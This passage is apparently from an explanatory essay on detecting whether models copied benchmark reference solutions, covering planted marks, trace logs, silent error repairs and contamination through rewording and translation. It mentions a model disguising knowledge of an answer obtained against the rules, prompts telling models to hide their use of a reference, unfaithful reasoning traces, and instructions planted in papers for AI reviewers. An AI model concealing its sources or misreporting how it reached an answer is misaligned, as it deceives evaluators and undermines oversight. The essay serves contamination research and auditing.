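Planted errors can mislead people who use a benchmark honestly. If a tenth of the questions have their marked answer picked at random from ten options, a perfect solver would score about 91%. The maker can leave those questions out of the official score, and Cheng and colleagues suggest adding them as extra questions instead of replacing real ones. But others who download the benchmark can't exclude the planted questions without a list of them, and publishing that list would help developers remove the marks from their training data.

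A planted error can also damage a model whose developer included the benchmark in the training data by accident. In a demonstration with one trigger phrase, Llama-2 gave the planted answer to 9.2% of the planted questions before training on them and 97.5% afterwards. Several of DyePack's phrases, such as "What's your top pick?", are ones an ordinary user might write. A model that had learned to answer C whenever it saw one could give that user a wrong answer. CapBencher largely avoids this problem because every answer in its key is correct.

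Developers can filter out some marks. Good models' answers will differ from most of DyePack's planted answers, so a developer could delete questions where several models' answers don't match the key. Reviewers could also remove the instructions planted in ICML's papers, and Agarwal and colleagues concede that the method may catch only the most careless reviewers. Even when nobody removed the instructions, some models didn't follow them. But planted phrases often survive light rewording. *Detecting LLM-Written Peer Reviews* (2025), an earlier version of the paper behind ICML's method, found that over 94% of marked reviews kept their marks after paraphrasing.

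Some people object to traps on principle. Critics accused Merriam of entrapment, and a commenter on Daily Nous argued that fewer students would have cheated if he had had the old exam taken down. Merriam replied that he hadn't encouraged anyone to cheat. The objection is weaker for marks in a benchmark that its maker was going to publish anyway, but users may reasonably expect to be told that some of the answers are false.

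The Daily Princetonian's *Math TA posted false solution online to catch students* (2020) describes a trap that closely resembles a marked reference solution. A teaching assistant in a linear algebra course posted a wrong solution containing an unrelated theorem on a homework website. At least 21 students came under suspicion, 17 of them only because of that problem. The website later deleted the account's solutions as nonsense written to look reasonable. They could have misled people who weren't taking the course.

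The course also allowed students to work together, so a student could have learned the theorem from a friend without visiting the website. A random mark would have had the same weakness, because it can show that some information came from the marked solution but not that the person or model who reproduced it saw the solution directly.

The guarantee against false accusations also fails if someone can guess the random choices. This could happen if the maker publishes the program that drew them and its random seed. It could also happen if a language model made the choices, since Parikh found that models tend to make the same arbitrary choices. Suppose a model chose the numbers for a CapBencher key and picked 5 in 60% of cases. Another model that always added 5 could then score 60% without having seen the key, far above the supposed ceiling of 25%.

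A mark can also spread beyond the text that contained it. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had drawn Harry Potter's name at random from a list. A model trained without her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than the other names on the list, because his name appears on so many other pages.

In the 1930s, two mapmakers invented the town of Agloe, New York, to catch copiers. Someone later opened the Agloe General Store there, and the county came to treat the town as real, so another mapmaker could have included it without copying the map. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend marks that carry no useful information and that people are unlikely to read, such as a random string hidden in a web page's code. Such a string can show that a developer trained a model on the page, but unlike a name or a detour planted in a solution, it would probably never appear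 in a reasoning trace.

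## What can a match, or its absence, not tell us?

A match that chance can't explain still doesn't show how the reference solution reached the model or whether the model needed it. A model may also rely on the solution throughout and produce a trace with no match.

### Prompt, memory or a third text?

The name zeta looks the same in a trace whether the model read it in the prompt, found it on a website, memorised it or learned it from an old workbook. An investigator needs records other than the trace to tell these apart.

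| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, with any attached files | Whether the model had the solution in front of it | Whether the model had also memorised it |
| Log of searches and opened pages | When the agent found the solution | What the agent already knew |
| Search of the training data | Whether the data contained the solution, or a third text with the same oddity | Whether the model learned it, and whether the search missed a reworded copy |
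| Dates of publication and of the end of training | Whether the model could have seen this solution in training | Whether it saw an older source |

The most useful thing in a log is the order of events. If an agent wrote zeta before it opened the page with the solution, it must have got the name elsewhere. Wang and colleagues used logs in this way to compare an agent's tentative answers just before and just after it retrieved a leaked answer. On MedMCQA, accuracy rose from 19% to 79% in a single turn. (They counted turns without an answer as wrong, which exaggerates the jump.)

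In one run, the agent took its answer from the homework site Chegg. Websites sometimes list the options in a different order, which could mislead the agent for a turn or two. An answer letter that is correct only in the website's order would be strong evidence that the answer came from that website.

Outsiders often can't get such logs. For commercial agents, Wang and colleagues had only the final answers, summaries and lists of visited pages. They could tell that an agent had visited a page with the answer, but not what it did next. Outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training data either.

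A model may also have memorised a solution that is in its prompt, so it could copy from memory, the prompt or both. If the model still writes zeta in control traces, where the prompt doesn't contain the solution, it has another source for zeta or writes it out of habit.

### When a model wrote the reference solution

A match may also arise because a model wrote the reference solution. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) used worked solutions to problems from AIME and Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers sampled solutions from a leading model, kept the correct ones, and had a model rewrite each one to stop just before the final answer. They collected ten solutions per problem.

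Suppose one of these solutions calls a total zeta, and so does a later trace from the same leading model. If the model writes zeta in 25% of its traces without access to the solution and 30% with access, the likelihood ratio is only 1.2, compared with 150 in the original example. An investigator who assumed that a person wrote the solution might nevertheless conclude from the match that the model had memorised it.

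Filtering for correct answers makes this problem worse because it removes many of the mistakes that a trace and a reference solution could share. That leaves mainly names, detours and the order of steps, which are the features most likely to reflect a model's habits. The rewriting can also add a second model's habits.

Dates help if the investigator compares the solution's date with the model's as well as the trace's. A reference solution older than the suspect trace may still be younger than the model, which could already have been writing zeta for months. If the model's training ended before anyone wrote the solution, the model can't have memorised it. If an earlier version of the model wrote the solution, the newer version may have inherited the habit without seeing the solution. A human name on the solution doesn't prove that a person wrote it, because people use chatbots to write solutions.

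### Did the model need the solution?

A match shows that two texts are alike, but not whether the model needed the solution. That requires comparing the model's success rates with and without access to the solution. A model that solves a problem in nine out of ten attempts alone and ten out of ten with the solution gained little from it, even if it copied every word. But if the model never succeeds alone and always succeeds with the solution, it depended on the solution, even if the two texts have no unusual wording in common.

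Models can copy from a solution without benefiting from it. In *Solving Is Not Drawing*, Peng, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked five models to write code that draws diagrams for olympiad geometry problems. When the prompt also contained the full reference solution, the code became slightly more similar to the human-written code on nearly every measure of overlap. But a model judge scored all five models' diagrams lower on average with the solution than without it. GPT-5.4-mini's average fell from 46.4 to 37.9 out of 100.

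Models can also benefit from a solution without visibly copying it. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) gave a model the first 80% of the sentences in human-written solutions to hard maths problems. The model solved a further 5.85% of the problems, none of which it had solved in 64 unaided attempts. Yet it almost always wrote its own reasoning, even when it had the full solution. The model would probably have solved a few of these problems in another 64 unaided attempts, so the true benefit may be somewhat smaller.

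Careful reading can reveal more than a search for matching text. Tang and colleagues, for example, use a rubric to separate stating an answer from relying on it. In *Learning from Repaired Reasoning*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2026) combined this kind of reading with a comparison of success rates. They gave Qwen3-4B the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, first without and then with worked solutions. Another model looked for correct answers in which Qwen had taken a necessary conclusion from the solution without deriving or checking it anywhere.

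| Exam | Without the solution | With the solution | With the solution, excluding unsupported borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 71.7% | 99.2% | 75.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.5% | 98.3% | 73.3% |

In one trace, Qwen asked "But why 56?" and then accepted the number because the reference solution gave it.

The last column is only slightly higher than the first, but this gap may understate how much the solutions helped Qwen. Qwen could solve about 70% of these problems alone, so some of the excluded answers were probably to problems it could have solved. The trace shows that Qwen copied the 56 in that attempt. To find out whether it could have derived the number, we would have to look at its unaided attempts at the same problem.

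A model can also have frequent access to answers without much effect on its score. In a sample of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of them. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it could have given most of the leaked answers anyway. But this doesn't show that Gemini could work them out, because turning off search doesn't remove anything it had memorised. The closest substitute for removing memorised solutions is to test the model on new problems of the same difficulty.

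A log occasionally shows how the model got its answer in a single run, as when Mythos Preview built and tested a fix before it recalled the gold patch. More often, the trace doesn't reliably show this. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* used small models and artificial maths problems whose traces a program can check. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers followed an invalid trace. Models trained on traces from unrelated problems never wrote a valid one, but they still got 82% of the answers right on problems no longer than those in their training. A trace can therefore resemble somebody else's solution while contributing little to the answer. Larger models may rely on their traces more than these did.

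### Copying that leaves no marks

In the invented counts for the pen problem, 66% of traces with access contain the half-boxes, the name zeta or both, compared with about 2% of control traces. The likelihood ratio for finding neither is therefore

> 34% ÷ 98% ≈ 0.35

If the investigator initially put the probability of access at 50%, finding neither mark lowers it only to 26%. If the reference solution had contained only the steps 7 × 12 = 84 and 84 − 19 = 65, it would have had no marks to copy, so their absence from a trace would not be evidence for or against access.

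The prompt in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) tells the model to hide the reference and write a monologue that sounds like a first encounter with the problem. Hesitations and changes of mind in such a trace are no evidence that the model worked alone. Anthropic has also observed a model disguising its knowledge of an answer it had obtained against the rules.

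A model can also recover from an error without mentioning it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into models' reasoning on GSM8K problems and let the models continue. In 55% to 78% of cases, three DeepSeek-R1 models carried the mistake through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but then gave the right final answer. For example, one model concluded that the answer was $20 and then answered $18. The R1 models openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of cases. The silent recoveries also occurred on new, unpublished problems, so memorised answers don't fully explain them.

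If a model copied the wrong total of 86 from the pen solution, it might still answer 65. An investigator who checked only final answers would then miss the copying.

A wrong number followed by an answer that doesn't fit it is one of the strongest signs of copying, but a model could also produce this pattern by making the mistake itself and silently recovering. Phan and colleagues found that this was rare when they hadn't inserted an error, at a rate of at most 1.9%. A control rate that high would limit the likelihood ratio to about 53, although a specific jump from 86 to 65 should be much rarer than mismatches in general.

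Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for silent repairs in ordinary answers to maths and physics questions. They found them in 0% to 2.1% of correct answers, depending on the model and benchmark. In a problem about bananas, GPT-4o wrote the impossible equation y = 2 × y, but later used the correct value of 140 without comment and got the right answer.

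Arcuschin and colleagues think contamination probably explains these cases, since the benchmarks were older than the models and a model that has memorised an answer can reach it despite a mistake. But they didn't show that the models had memorised these particular problems. Some of the supposed mistakes are also trivial, such as a statement that a woman should stand at least one foot beyond the range of a dragon's fire.

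Another of their examples shows how hard it is to tell from a repair whether a model had memorized the answer. DeepSeek V3 calculated that a banana cost −$60, inferred that the question must contain an error, and continued with $60, which led to the answer in the key. The model may have memorized that answer, but dropping the minus sign is also the obvious way to make sense of the question.

### Rewording and translation

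A model can learn a benchmark problem from a text that shares almost none of its wording. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for texts with the same meaning as benchmark problems. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks.

One MBPP task is to flatten a nested list. The benchmark's solution uses a stack of unfinished items and a variable named `c_num`. A matching program in the training data uses a different method, without the stack or that name. A model that learned from this program could solve the task without reproducing any distinctive features of the benchmark's solution. The program's author may never have seen MBPP, since many programmers write functions like this.

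Training on rewritten benchmark problems can still raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. The model's score rose from 66% to about 86%, both on that half and on the half it hadn't seen in any form, but it did not improve on a similar benchmark. Looking for copied solutions would be useless on the unseen half because the model had no solution to copy. The effect varied, and rewritten logic puzzles from another benchmark hardly helped.

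Translation hides wording even more thoroughly. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained two models on test questions translated from English into seven languages, then tested them in English. Training on a French version of MathQA, a set of maths problems, raised Llama 3 8B's English score from 42.0% to 95.1%.

The researchers also tested whether the models could reproduce the original answer options. On MMLU, the Llama model trained on the English questions scored 73.3% on this test, and the clean model scored 10.0%. Every model trained on a translation scored below 5%, so the test made these models look less contaminated than the clean one. Training on a translation didn't always raise benchmark scores, however. A Korean version of one science benchmark lowered Llama's score, perhaps because the translation was poor.

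Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, found a similar effect with Arabic. Training on translated MMLU questions improved the English scores of all four models they tested, and raised Mistral-7B's from 57.7% to 69.0%. A test based on token probabilities did no better than chance at detecting this training. A variant of Deng and colleagues' deleted-option test gave a clear signal mainly for one model.

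Abbas and colleagues suggest comparing a model's answers across languages. One Qwen model gave the same answer in English, Arabic and French to 9% of the questions before it saw the translations, and to as many as 80% afterwards. A model that knows the answers would also be consistent, so they don't treat consistency as proof of contamination. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) also concludes that no single method is enough to detect contamination across languages.

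Translating a worked solution should affect its mistakes and oddities much as paraphrasing does. But neither translation experiment used worked solutions, so nobody has measured how often these features remain after translation.

### How much evidence is enough?

The answer depends on what the investigator will do with the result. Let F be the harm from acting when the model didn't copy, and M the harm from failing to act when it did. Acting is the better choice if the probability of copying is greater than

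> F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to drop a trace from a training set, and keeping a copied trace does as much harm as losing five good ones. The developer should then drop the trace if the probability that it was copied is above 1 ÷ 6, or about 17%. In the pen example, the half-boxes alone gave a probability of 23%, so the developer should drop the trace.

Withdrawing a benchmark score needs more evidence, because people use the score to compare models. It also depends on how much the copying changed the score. One copied trace barely changes it, and even many may not change it much if the model could have solved the problems alone.

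The Educational Testing Service makes a similar decision about exam scores. Its *Scoring Policies* for a teacher certification exam let it cancel a score if there is "substantial evidence" that the score is invalid, which means enough to persuade a reasonable person. This is a lower standard than showing that the score is more likely invalid than valid.

Several safeguards make the low standard easier to defend. ETS explains in a booklet for test takers that it handles misconduct under separate procedures, so it can question a score without accusing anyone of cheating. Two groups of staff review each case, and if one member of the final panel finds the evidence insufficient, ETS reports the score. Someone whose score is in doubt can also cancel it and take another test for free. A benchmark's organisers could similarly offer to retest a model on unpublished problems instead of arguing about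 whether it copied.

Accusing a developer of cheating requires much stronger evidence. If a false accusation is 99 times as harmful as a missed case, the threshold is a probability of 99%, and the half-boxes and zeta together gave only 62%. Even a much better match would not prove intent, because developers collect training data from the web and can include a benchmark's solutions by accident. A planted mark could make it nearly certain that a model had learned from a marked solution, but showing that anyone at the company knew would take internal records or a witness.
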